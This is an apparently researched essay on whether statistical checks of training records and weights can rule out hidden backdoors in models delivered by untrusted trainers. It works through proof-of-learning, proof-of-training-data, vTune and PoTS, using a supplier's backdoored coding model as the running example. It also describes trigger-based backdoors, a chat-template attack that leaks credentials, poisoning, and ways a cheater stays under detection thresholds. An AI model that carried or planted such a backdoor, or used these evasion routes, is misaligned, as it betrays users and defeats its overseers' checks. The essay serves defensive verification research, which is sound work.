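# Whether learning-based checks on model weights and training runs can rule out hidden changes in behaviour

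## What verifying a model from an untrusted trainer means

In AI governance, verification means checking developers' claims about how they made their models, what the models can do and how safe they are. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verification as one of six capacities needed to govern AI, and lists many unsolved problems in it. Verification is hardest when the developer may be lying. When one party trains a model and another receives it, the receiver wants to know that nobody has planted behaviour in it that the stated training would not have produced.

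Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a fairly short program uses to turn an input, such as a typed request, into an output. A training run sets these numbers automatically. It typically starts with random weights, feeds the model data in small batches, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the model's error. Large runs repeat this step thousands or millions of times. The trainer (the party that produces the weights) usually saves copies of them at intervals, called checkpoints. Firms often take a finished general model from someone else and train it a little further on specialised data, which is called fine-tuning.

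A person can learn almost nothing about what a model will do by reading its weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, contrast this with ordinary software, whose code an auditor can inspect. An untrusted trainer could therefore make hidden behavioural changes, meaning deliberate alterations that ordinary tests do not show. The best-known kind is the backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a single odd word, but Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also lists sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words.

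### A coding model from a supplier

For example, a company might pay a supplier to fine-tune an open model, one whose weights anybody can download, on the company's code so that it can help the company's programmers. The supplier sends back a file of weights, and the model does well on the usual tests. The security team worries that a secret phrase in a request might make the model write code that does what the programmer asked but also contacts a host unknown to the company. In this example, the supplier is the trainer and the company is the verifier, the party that checks the model.

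Organisations often outsource training because chips and expertise are expensive. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *OVIG* that a provider might then cheat, either to save computation or to insert a backdoor. More testing will probably not rule out a backdoor. If the trigger is three words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion candidates. At a million prompts a day, the company would need about 2,700 years to try each of them once, even if it already knew that the trigger was a three-word phrase.

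*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates an attack on a coding model for OpenHands, a popular open-source programming agent. An everyday developer's phrase caused the agent to put a link to an outside address into the web application it was writing, and the stolen data included a login token for the developer's working environment. In five trials without the phrase, the researchers inspected every generated file and found nothing odd. The attack left the weights untouched and changed the chat template, a small text file that wraps each request before the model receives it. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn of a related danger from training, where poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

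### How a change gets in

Hidden changes can come from a malicious supplier or from an attacker who poisons what an honest supplier uses. A malicious supplier has the most freedom, since it controls the data, the code and the random choices of the run, and can declare one procedure while following another. But an honest supplier may train on poisoned data. Code models learn from public code, and *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who only posts malicious examples to public repositories. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives an example in which a phrase in the comment describing a function leads a model trained on such data to write code that skips a standard check on the identity of the server it connects to. The open model that the supplier started from may also already contain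 a backdoor. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), poisoned models may keep their backdoors even after fine-tuning on clean data.

Someone can also add a hidden change after clean training by editing the weights file. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported that Microsoft researchers had planted a backdoor by modifying a few dormant neurons, the small computing units that the weights connect.

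These routes call for different checks. If the company repeats the supplier's training and compares results, it may well catch a supplier who departed from the declared procedure. It won't detect poisoned data this way, because faithfully repeating the training on poisoned data reproduces the backdoor. It can detect a later edit only if it compares the delivered file with the end point of the repeated run closely enough to notice a few changed numbers among billions.

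### What the verifier holds

How much the company can check depends on what it has access to. With black-box access, it can only send the model requests and read the answers. In a method from Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), the customer adds a few backdoor examples to the training data as marks and later tests whether the model responds to them. This catches a provider who takes the fee and returns the base model unchanged, but it doesn't reveal what else the provider did. Su and colleagues object to this whole family of methods because a provider can preserve the customer's marks and still tamper with the training.

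White-box access means the company can also read the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. Kaneko's definition also includes every system prompt and configuration file the model needs to run. Given the chat-template attack, this broader definition seems right.

In the running example, the company has something even better, a copy of the open model that the supplier started from. It can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what the supplier changed. *ServeGuard* (2026) builds on such a comparison for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a fine-tuner attaches to a public model. It certifies that an adapter opens no new channel of a certain kind that the operator's monitoring would miss. The buyer still has any exposure that the public model already had. How reassuring the result is depends on whether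 the public model deserves trust, because a backdoor that was already in it does not show up in the difference.

The most a supplier can hand over is the full training transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) defines this as the run's settings (including random seeds), the data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. With a transcript, the verifier can use re-execution, which means loading a checkpoint, rerunning part of the claimed training, and checking whether it produces the next checkpoint.

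The trainer writes the transcript and can forge it. In Shavit's simplest example, the trainer claims that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training happened. Repeating an honest run also doesn't give exactly the same result. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. These small differences accumulate over a run, so a verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, and a cheater can try to stay within that tolerance.

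### Three claims that often travel together

When a supplier says that its model is "verified", it could mean any of these:

1. These are the weights we agreed on.
2. These weights came from this data and this code.
3. These weights behave as intended.

The claim about identity is the easy one to verify. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without altering the fingerprint. Checking the hash guards against a problem Aguirre and Millet describe, in which an auditor certifies one model and the provider quietly puts a different one into service. But a matching hash doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) makes a similar point about safer file formats, which stop attackers from hiding malicious programs in a weights file but don't prevent malicious behaviour in the model itself.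 The same survey found that few people use model signing and that no standard integrity check works across platforms.

The claim about origin needs evidence of the training process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces this idea to proof-of-learning, a scheme in which the trainer provides checkpoints that the verifier partly recomputes. Aguirre and Millet instead use a security chip found in most servers to bind the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its output. Their text shows how the claims get mixed up. They write that a verifier can attest that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but later concede that the project has yet to deal with poisoned models and datasets. The certificate supports the claim about origin, but the absence of backdoors is a claim about behaviour, which follows only if the data was clean.

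Nobody can currently certify a large model's behaviour directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that the techniques for understanding how such models work internally are inadequate for verifying them to other parties. Mathematical proofs about what a network can output exist for small systems, such as collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, but Reuel and colleagues note that such proofs remain largely untested on advanced models.

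Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If a supplier secretly skips half the training, the claim about origin is false, but the model may be harmless. A model may also be dangerous even though the supplier did everything as promised. Poisoned data can cause this, and so can ordinary training: *Securing Code Understanding* studies backdoor-like weaknesses that arise in normally trained code models without an attacker. In the chat-template case, all three claims could be true of the weights while the coding assistant leaked credentials.

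### Guarantees, detection rates and deterrence

Suppose the company wants to check the claim about origin. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines what counts as a valid check, called a proof-of-training-data. The trainer submits a dataset and a record of the run, and the verifier accepts or rejects them.

- Completeness: if the submission is honest, $\Pr[\text{accept}] \ge 1-\delta_1$.
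- Soundness: for every computationally feasible cheater who submits a false dataset, $\Pr[\text{reject}] \ge 1-\delta_2$.

Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ should be far below one half. Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier who accepts everybody has perfect completeness and one who rejects everybody has perfect soundness. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that the two trade off in practice too, since a stricter check catches more cheaters but also turns away more honest trainers.

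A security guarantee is a stated bound on the chance that any feasible cheater passes the check. This covers cheaters who know exactly how the check works and excludes only those who would need impossible amounts of computation, for instance to break a hash. Some definitions are more lenient. Choi and colleagues observe that proof-of-learning aims to stop only cheaters who use less computation than honest training would have required. That makes sense if the worry is a thief who falsely claims to have trained a model, but it is not enough for the company, whose supplier might be willing to use twice as much computation to get a backdoor through.

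A guarantee also has to state which deviations it covers. Nguyen and colleagues re-run $k$ randomly chosen segments of a training run. If a fraction $s$ of the segments is pure fabrication, and the trainer cannot learn the choice before committing to the record, the check catches the cheat with probability at least

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

If a tenth of the run is fabricated, re-running twenty segments has about an 88% chance of catching it. If only one segment in a thousand is fabricated, the chance is about 2%. The formula is valid in both cases, but only the first result would reassure the company. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that a check that takes much less computation than retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. Guarantees can also depend on assumptions about the system used for the check. Liu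 and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, prove completeness and soundness against a malicious trainer, but their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or tamper with a piece of protected software running on the trainer's own machines.

To measure a detection rate, by contrast, researchers collect some backdoored models or dishonest runs, apply the check, and count how many it catches. *PoTS* (2025), for example, reports that its check greatly reduces an attacker's success even when triggers appear in up to 10% of the training data. Such results are informative about attackers who resemble those tested, but they may not hold for an adaptive attacker, such as a supplier who obtains the detector and keeps adjusting the backdoor until it passes. Testing against an adaptive attacker makes the evidence much stronger. Su and colleagues let an attacker who knew their acceptance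 rule optimise against it, and no attack succeeded in any of their settings. However, that result covers only one method of optimisation, and they aim to catch only deviations that leave a visible mark on the gradients, the computed directions in which training shifts the weights. Nguyen and colleagues describe the statistical part of their own system as offering "empirically calibrated guarantees, not cryptographic ones", which seems right.

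Verification can also aim to deter cheating. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a trainer that wants to cheat but will do so only if it can still look compliant. An imperfect check can be enough to deter such a trainer. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep a secret stock of tests, as nuclear inspectors do, because the trainer then has to commit to an account of its training before knowing which tests it will face. Secret tests may deter a cheater, but they cannot support a guarantee in the sense above, which has to hold even when the cheater knows the tests.

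Su and colleagues instead have the provider post a deposit that it forfeits if caught cheating. As a rough estimate, if the check catches a cheat with probability $p$, and undetected cheating is worth $G$ to the provider, the deposit must exceed $G(1-p)/p$ to make cheating unprofitable on average. At $p = 2\%$, that is 49 times $G$. $G$ is small for a provider that wants to save on electricity, but it could easily exceed the value of the whole contract for one that wants access to a bank's servers. A provider working for a government may not be motivated by money at all.

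### Learning-based verification, and who holds what

Learning-based verification relies on statistical regularities of training, or of trained models, rather than on a proof. The verifier knows from experience what honest runs look like, such as how the error falls and how far the weights move between checkpoints, and treats a run that looks different as suspicious. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training* (2024) separates checks that retrain from checks that only examine statistics, and finds that the security of both depends on conjecture and experiment. Checks that retrain belong in this category when the verifier sets the tolerance for mismatches from measurements on honest runs, because the verdict then depends on those statistics.

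Researchers disagree about what such checks can deliver. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues introduced the idea of checking the training record, and Choi and colleagues later took the same approach. Others, including CrowdStrike in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), would scan the finished weights (LoRA is a common type of adapter). *Verde* (2025) argues that the heuristic checks on training "lack rigorous security guarantees" and proposes verifying the computation itself, by having several parties run it and a referee settle any disputes between them. Some researchers pursue cryptographic proofs of training, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) belongs to a line of work on backdoors that no inspection of the weights can reveal, at least for certain kinds of network. Kaneko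 replies that a backdoor cannot have that sort of cryptographic protection if its trigger rule entered the model only through the labels of poisoned data.

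## The case for statistical checks on the training record

Repeating the whole run would be the most direct way to check a training transcript, but it would take as much computing as the training did. Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditing every model this way would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024) reviewed cryptographic proofs of training in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* and reported that these proofs slowed training down about a thousandfold.

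Even a complete repeat of the training run might not settle the question, because rounding differences can make the results diverge. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 passes through its data, then trained it again from the same starting weights with the same examples in the same order. The two copies ended up 0.955 times as far apart as two models trained independently. For the larger ResNet-50, the figure was 0.815. When they instead repeated the run one step at a time, starting each step from the saved weights, the figure fell to 0.001 for ResNet-20 and 0.002 for ResNet-50. Software settings meant to make the arithmetic repeatable reduced the full-run figure to 0.569 for ResNet-20, but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not reduce the figure for ResNet-50. So a verifier can only compare short stretches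 of a run, unless both parties arrange for re-execution that matches to the last bit.

People who favour statistical checks argue that checking short stretches of the training record is enough. Honest training moves the weights in small steps, and each step leaves traces of the examples that caused it. A trainer who invents a record has to fake all these traces at once, without doing the training that normally produces them.

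Many of the lies that matter misstate a substantial part of the training run. Choi and colleagues note, for example, that a developer might understate the amount of data it used so as to stay below a regulatory threshold, secretly start from somebody else's weights, or conceal a whole category of data, such as text on writing cyberattacks. A check that usually catches large lies may be enough against Shavit's covert adversary. The argument is weaker for backdoors, which may need very little data.

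### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues were mainly worried about theft, where someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, and the real owner settles the dispute by producing the record of the training run. They also considered developers who distribute parts of a run to strangers' computers. In both cases, they count a forgery as successful only if it takes less computation than the training, and they assume the forger doesn't know the random choices the real trainer made.

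The trainer logs four things:

- a checkpoint every $k$ steps
- the list of examples used in each step
- a hash of those examples, so that the trainer cannot substitute others later
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights

It then encrypts the log for the verifier and signs it. A public timestamp stops a thief who copies the log from claiming to have had it first.

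The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier uses a standard statistical test to compare them with the distribution the trainer claims to have used. This test is quite sensitive. On average, ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were barely better than guessing. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning, and so does any model it came from. The supplier in the coding example would therefore have to produce a training record for the open model, or the company would have to take that model on trust.

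Next, the verifier measures the distance between each checkpoint and the one after it. For each pass through the data it picks the $Q$ largest of these changes. It loads the checkpoint before each one, repeats the $k$ logged steps, and compares its own result $W'_{t+k}$ with the trainer's $W_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

$$\lVert W'_{t+k}-W_{t+k}\rVert \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance. One failure is enough to reject the record. The tolerance has to be larger than the worst mismatch between honest repeats and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Where it should lie in that range depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the checkpoint interval, so somebody has to calibrate it beforehand.

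The verifier re-runs the largest changes because a forger who attaches a short, low-compute run to a stolen model leaves a jump where the two meet. In the experiments, this jump was about as large as the distance between unrelated models and much larger than any step in an honest run. Re-running the largest step in each pass always included the jump. A verifier who re-ran the same number of steps chosen at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

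The share of training that the verifier must repeat depends on how often the trainer saves checkpoints. If a pass takes $S$ steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps, and the verifier re-runs $Q$ segments per pass, that share is $Qk/S$. With one checkpoint per pass, $k=S$, so re-running even one segment per pass means repeating the entire run. To reduce the share to a tenth with $Q=1$, the trainer has to save ten checkpoints per pass, or 2,000 over the 200 passes. Saving that many is manageable for a small image classifier but would be a serious burden for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

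The security argument depends on a conjecture that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible starting point always takes at least as much computation as training. The researchers supported this with experiments but knew of no way to prove it. Others later showed that proof-of-learning accepts false records made with a fraction of the computation needed for training, as Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*.

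### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal. The honest trainer uses an ordered dataset $D^*$ and settings $M^*$, and ends with weights $W^*$ and a witness $J^*$, which is evidence about the run (in their scheme, the series of checkpoints). The cheater knows all of this and tries to produce a false dataset $D \ne D^*$, with matching settings and a matching witness, for the same final weights. Completeness and soundness must hold even if the cheater uses more compute than the original training run.

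Choi and colleagues break the definition down into two requirements. Uniqueness means that the trainer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would have produced the same weights. Faithfulness means that checkpoints fail the check if the claimed training could not have produced them. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristics and an opening proposal, and don't claim to have proved that the tests satisfy either requirement, so the definition is best read as a target.

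For faithfulness, the most reliable test is still to re-run a segment. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the trainer's checkpoints before and after segment $i$, and let $\hat W_i$ be the verifier's own result. The normalised reproduction error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}.$$

The numerator is the mismatch and the denominator is the average distance the two versions moved. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The division matters because the same mismatch would be alarming in a segment where the weights had moved only 1 unit. A segment counts as reproducible if the error stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$ in nearly all repeats.

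Since re-running is expensive, the verifier needs something cheaper to decide which segments deserve it. Choi and colleagues use the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just read. A model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicts that example. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\mathbb E_{d'\in D_v}[\mathcal L(d',W)]-\mathcal L(d,W),$$

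where $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a validation set, meaning examples kept out of training. The score is positive when the model does better on $d$ than on unseen text. Subtracting from the validation loss removes the general improvement that training brings, and leaves what is particular to $d$.

In an honest run, the average score for a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, and then fades. The change from one checkpoint to the next makes this clearer:

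$$\Delta_{\mathcal M}(d,i)=\mathcal M(d,W_i)-\mathcal M(d,W_{i-1}).$$

If the trainer used the claimed data between two checkpoints, this jump should be large for that data at that point in the run and small elsewhere. The pattern disappeared in a test that compared honest checkpoints with a data order the model had not followed. Invented checkpoints don't show it either, because no training produced them.

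The jumps also give a bound on how much of the claimed data the trainer skipped. Take the jumps for the validation examples and find the cut-off below which the lowest tenth of them fall. An example that the trainer skipped is like a validation example, so it has about a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off. An example that the model did train on rarely falls that low. Write $F(A)$ for the share of a set $A$ that falls below the cut-off, and $\Pi_i$ for the data claimed for segment $i$. If the trainer skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of that data, then $F(\Pi_i)$ should be at least $\kappa F(D_v)$, and therefore

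$$\kappa \le \lambda = \frac{F(\Pi_i)}{F(D_v)}.$$

If 1% of the claimed examples fall below the cut-off, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of the data. If 5% do, the trainer could have skipped up to half. A high $\lambda$ gives the verifier a reason to re-run that segment, though it doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything. These bounds assume that skipped examples behave like randomly chosen unseen ones.

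### Deriving the random seed from the data

Uniqueness needs a different defence. A trainer who can choose the starting weights, or the order of the examples, has a lot of freedom to construct a false history that ends in the right place. Choi and colleagues remove most of this freedom by computing the run's random seed from the dataset itself:

$$s = H(h_1 \circ \dots \circ h_n \circ r), \qquad h_j = H(d_j).$$

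Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, $h_j$ is the hash of the $j$-th training example $d_j$, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose, to run several experiments on the same data. Public random generators turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order become the validation set, so the trainer cannot hand-pick it either.

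Changing one character in one example gives a completely different seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. A trainer who invents a second dataset can no longer design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular point in the run, because the trainer doesn't know where each example will fall until the dataset is complete.

The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms the starting weights directly. To confirm the order, it samples examples from the data assigned to a segment and counts how many have a memorisation jump above the median for the whole training set. If the trainer had used some other random order, about half of the sampled examples would be above the median, and the chance of finding 70 or more out of 100 would be about 1 in 25,000. The test shows only which segment an example belonged to, so the trainer must save at least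 two checkpoints per pass through the data.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that, for ordinary networks, it is hopeless for a trainer to keep trying seeds until an honest run on false data ends at the weights they want. The units within a layer can swap places, together with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of only ten units has about 3.6 million such arrangements. A random start is equally likely to lead to any of them, so if they lie far apart, the chance of landing near one particular set of weights is tiny. Choi and colleagues do not prove that they lie far apart. The argument fails for linear models, the simplest kind, because training them leads to nearly the same weights from any start.

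Fine-tuning doesn't begin from random weights, so the seed cannot determine the starting weights. This matters less in the coding example, because the company can compare the supplier's first checkpoint with its own copy of the open model. The seed can still determine the order of the fine-tuning data. Choi and colleagues describe a version of the method for trainers who receive datasets one after another, with a new seed for each dataset.

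### Which false records the tests caught

The main experiments used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also studied Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, has published the exact order of the training data.

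In the first test, two GPT-2 runs were joined after the ninth checkpoint and presented as one. The distance between checkpoints jumped at the join. The memorisation scores also revealed it, because the model after the join showed no remaining memorisation of the data supposedly used to train it earlier.

A forger can avoid the jump by inserting artificial checkpoints between the two ends. The researchers showed that choosing these checkpoints carefully can also keep the validation loss smooth, which defeats a verifier who relies on loss curves. But the artificial checkpoints lacked the memorisation pattern, and testing a 1% sample of the data was enough to detect this. The same test worked on the Pythia model with 1 billion weights.

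The experiments on skipped data left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and computed $\lambda$ from 1% of the examples, with 20 random seeds. The bound was tight for honest segments and consistently separated them from segments with even 5% missing. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models but was too loose to be much use on the smallest.

The memorisation tests did not detect undeclared extra data, the case closest to a planted backdoor, because a verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised examples that the verifier has never seen. However, the size of the weight changes spiked when the researchers added 50% more of the same kind of text to one segment, or computer code from GitHub equal to 5% of the segment. Re-running the segment then confirmed the mismatch. This is a success, but 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, and Choi and colleagues concede that modest additions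 to a few segments would escape detection.

The full protocol combines these tests. The verifier checks the data order in every segment and looks for skipped examples, a break in the validation loss and an unusual weight change. It marks suspicious segments to re-run and adds some at random, because a trainer who secretly added extra data to every segment would raise all the weight changes together and leave no outlier. In that case, re-running any segment should reveal the cheating.

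Without any re-execution, the tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1% as large as the segment, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same example. With 18 segments, re-running one adds another 5.6%, so the total added compute depends mostly on how many segments look suspicious.

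Encouragingly, the memorisation effect became clearer as the models grew, and in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights it was visible even with 0.1% of the data. In the smallest model it faded towards the end of training, probably because the learning rate had shrunk. A bigger problem is that the protocol requires the trainer to fix the dataset in advance. This rules out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily for coding models, because the model produces its own training examples as it goes.

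### Later schemes

Later researchers have mostly narrowed the problem. Chang and colleagues return to ownership disputes and add the condition that the verifier never sees the training data, which may be private. Their thief has the stolen model, the same training data and the original random seed, but wants to use fewer resources than honest training would require. They tested an existing scheme that uses only six statistics of the checkpoints, and found that a forged record matched the honest one on five. On the sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, the forgery scored slightly better (0.019 against 0.021, where a smaller value is supposed to indicate honest training).

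Their alternative uses trajectory matching, a technique for compressing datasets. The verifier takes a stretch of the claimed run, creates a small set of artificial images, and adjusts them until training on them moves the weights along nearly the same path. It then trains new networks on those images alone and tests them on real ones. If real data shaped the checkpoints, the artificial images should contain useful information about that data, and the new networks should do fairly well. Chang and colleagues prove that an honest run carries more information about its data than a run with manipulated training code, provided that the forger uses less compute than the honest trainer and that two assumptions about what such low-compute forgeries can do hold.

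The researchers tested the method with three image networks on two standard collections of small photographs, comparing the honest record with seven forged ones in each case. With the largest artificial sets (500 or 1,000 images), the honest record's accuracy was always higher, at 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets it was sometimes lower, and in the worst case the ratio was only 0.54. The margins grew with larger networks and the harder dataset, but the researchers have not yet tried the method on language models.

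The method also ranks rival training records, which a court needs when two parties claim the same model. But the company in the coding example has only one record from one supplier, with no other to rank it against. The threat model also excludes a supplier who trains on the agreed data plus some poisoned examples, because this takes more compute than training on the agreed data alone.

vTune, the marking method from Zhang and colleagues, is aimed at a provider who skips some or all of the fine-tuning, and it doesn't need a record of the run. The customer appends a trigger phrase to some of the prompts in its data and puts a fixed signature phrase at the start of the matching answers. Afterwards it sends about ten of the marked prompts and counts how many answers begin with the signature. The marks made up about 0.5% of the data in most experiments, and five marked examples were enough for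 a model to learn the signature, though two were not. On seven datasets, the probability of passing by guesswork was typically around $10^{-40}$. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the customer never sees the weights: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the signature every time.

The $10^{-40}$ is the estimated chance that a provider passes without having trained on the marks. Zhang and colleagues assume that a cheating provider guesses the most likely signature, and they estimate how likely that signature is from 1,600 samples, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A pass also doesn't show that the provider used all the data, or what else it trained on. In the main experiments, a model passed if a tenth of the marks worked. With 50 marks, a provider that trained on a random fifth of the data would pick up about ten of them and would almost certainly pass.

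*PoTS* (short for proof-of-training-steps) comes closest to the question of hidden behaviour, because its stated aim is to detect backdoors during training. It is meant to catch a developer who reports one batch of data and trains on another, or who secretly adds extra steps. The auditor repeats each step from the trainer's starting weights with the declared batch, but updates only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The auditor then compares this layer with the trainer's, and uses the variation between its own runs to set how much difference to tolerate.

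This shortcut is exact for a single step, since the update to the last layer depends only on the weights before the step. It also avoids most of the work of computing updates for the earlier layers, and checking a step was up to three times faster than training one. Over several steps the shortcut is no longer exact, because the trainer's earlier layers have changed while the auditor's have not. The researchers found that detection got worse when they checked up to four steps at once.

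Researchers fine-tuned four small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and planted backdoors that made the model either refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. When a tenth of a batch was poisoned, the refusal backdoor worked on 16% to 56% of requests containing the trigger. When a quarter was poisoned, it worked on 69% to 88%. For most of the models, the distance between the trainer's last layer and the auditor's grew noticeably once a tenth of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, it did so only once half the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers helped. Three hidden extra steps produced more than three times the distance that a single poisoned step did.

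These results support the claim that an auditor can detect when a batch differs from the declared one, which is somewhat narrower than detecting backdoors. The check catches undeclared examples whatever their purpose, but if the trainer declares the poisoned examples, repeating the step gives a matching result and the step passes. A tenth of a batch is also a lot of poison, and the experiments don't show what happens when a trainer spreads a smaller amount over many steps.

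The method also has strict practical requirements. The auditor must have the same hardware as the trainer, and the method doesn't suit adapters, which leave the last layer unchanged. The company in the coding example could use it only if the supplier fine-tuned the full model on chips that the company also had, and handed over the weights from immediately before and after each step being checked.

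## The case that statistical checks miss targeted changes

To keep the computation manageable, a verifier checks the training record by re-running only some segments and computing losses on only some examples. The verifier also has to allow for noise, because honest runs rarely match exactly. A trainer who wants to plant one particular behaviour can exploit both the sampling and the tolerance for noise. The sample will probably miss a change that affects few inputs or comes from few training steps. A change stays within the tolerance if it moves the weights or the test scores by less than honest runs differ from each other.

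Most of this argument is arithmetic, but the assumption that a useful backdoor can be that rare or that small needs evidence.

### The arithmetic for the coding model

Suppose the company simply runs more tests on the supplier's model. If the trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of the test inputs, the chance that $N$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the trigger, and the company would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Someone would then still have to notice that the resulting code contacts a strange host. If the supplier chose a phrase that nobody would type by accident, $p$ is practically zero and no realistic number of tests will help.

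Better statistics can't fix this. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves that any estimate of deployment risk from $N$ randomly drawn test results has a worst-case expected error at least proportional to $(1-p)^N$. The result concerns triggers that are rare in testing but common in use. One example would be a file path containing a company's name, which public test sets wouldn't include but the company's programmers would supply all day. The company can address this by running the tests on its own file systems, but it has no such remedy for a secret phrase.

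The company could also look for a drop in test scores. Suppose it gives the model 10,000 programming problems, drawn at random from a large pool, and expects an honest model to solve 80% of them. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000}} = 0.004,$$

or 0.4 percentage points. That is 40 problems. A backdoor that spoiled the answers to 20 problems would lower the score by 0.2 points, which is well within ordinary luck. For a drop of 0.01 points to stand out at two standard errors, the company would need about 64 million problems. Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this noise, but the company has no honest copy of the fine-tuned model to compare with. And if the trigger never occurs in the test, the backdoor probably won't change the score at all.

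Losses on clean text have a similar weakness. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how a language model's loss on clean text rises with $\varepsilon$, the corrupted share of its training data. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$ and the clean model sits at an optimum, the loss generally rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, because the loss is flat at its lowest point and a small shift in the weights barely raises it. Cutting the poison tenfold would then cut the increase in loss a hundredfold. In their training runs, however, the increase followed a non-integer power of $\varepsilon$ that changed with model size and training length, so a verifier shouldn't count on the exact rate. They also used more poison than backdoor studies do and did not measure backdoors. Lamerton and Roger (2026)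 give a more direct example in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models to secretly favour one politician, and the models' predictions on ordinary conversations shifted by less than 0.006 nats on average, which is close to zero.

Finally, suppose the supplier hands over a training record with 1,000 segments, one of which it altered, and the company re-runs ten at random. The chance of picking the altered one is

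$$\frac{10}{1{,}000} = 1\%.$$

For a 95% chance of catching a single tampered segment, the company would have to re-run 950 segments, which is nearly the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues make the same calculation for their own system, where the chance of drawing a single tampered segment was between 1.5% and 12%, depending on the length of the run. The tampering they have in mind is a planted backdoor. The check is much more likely to catch tampering that affects many segments.

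### What fits inside a tolerance

Even a verifier who picks the altered segment may accept it. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch in a segment as a share of the distance the weights moved, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest mismatch in the verifier's own honest run. On their small image classifier, whose arithmetic was not exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case the verifier re-ran a segment in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The fabricated run passed because the mismatch, 0.58, was below the tolerance of 0.65.

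Thresholds on training statistics leave similar room. One of Nguyen and colleagues' statistics, the effective signal, measures how consistently the entries $g_i$ of a gradient point in one direction:

$$\eta = \frac{\bar g^{\,2}}{\tfrac1n\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

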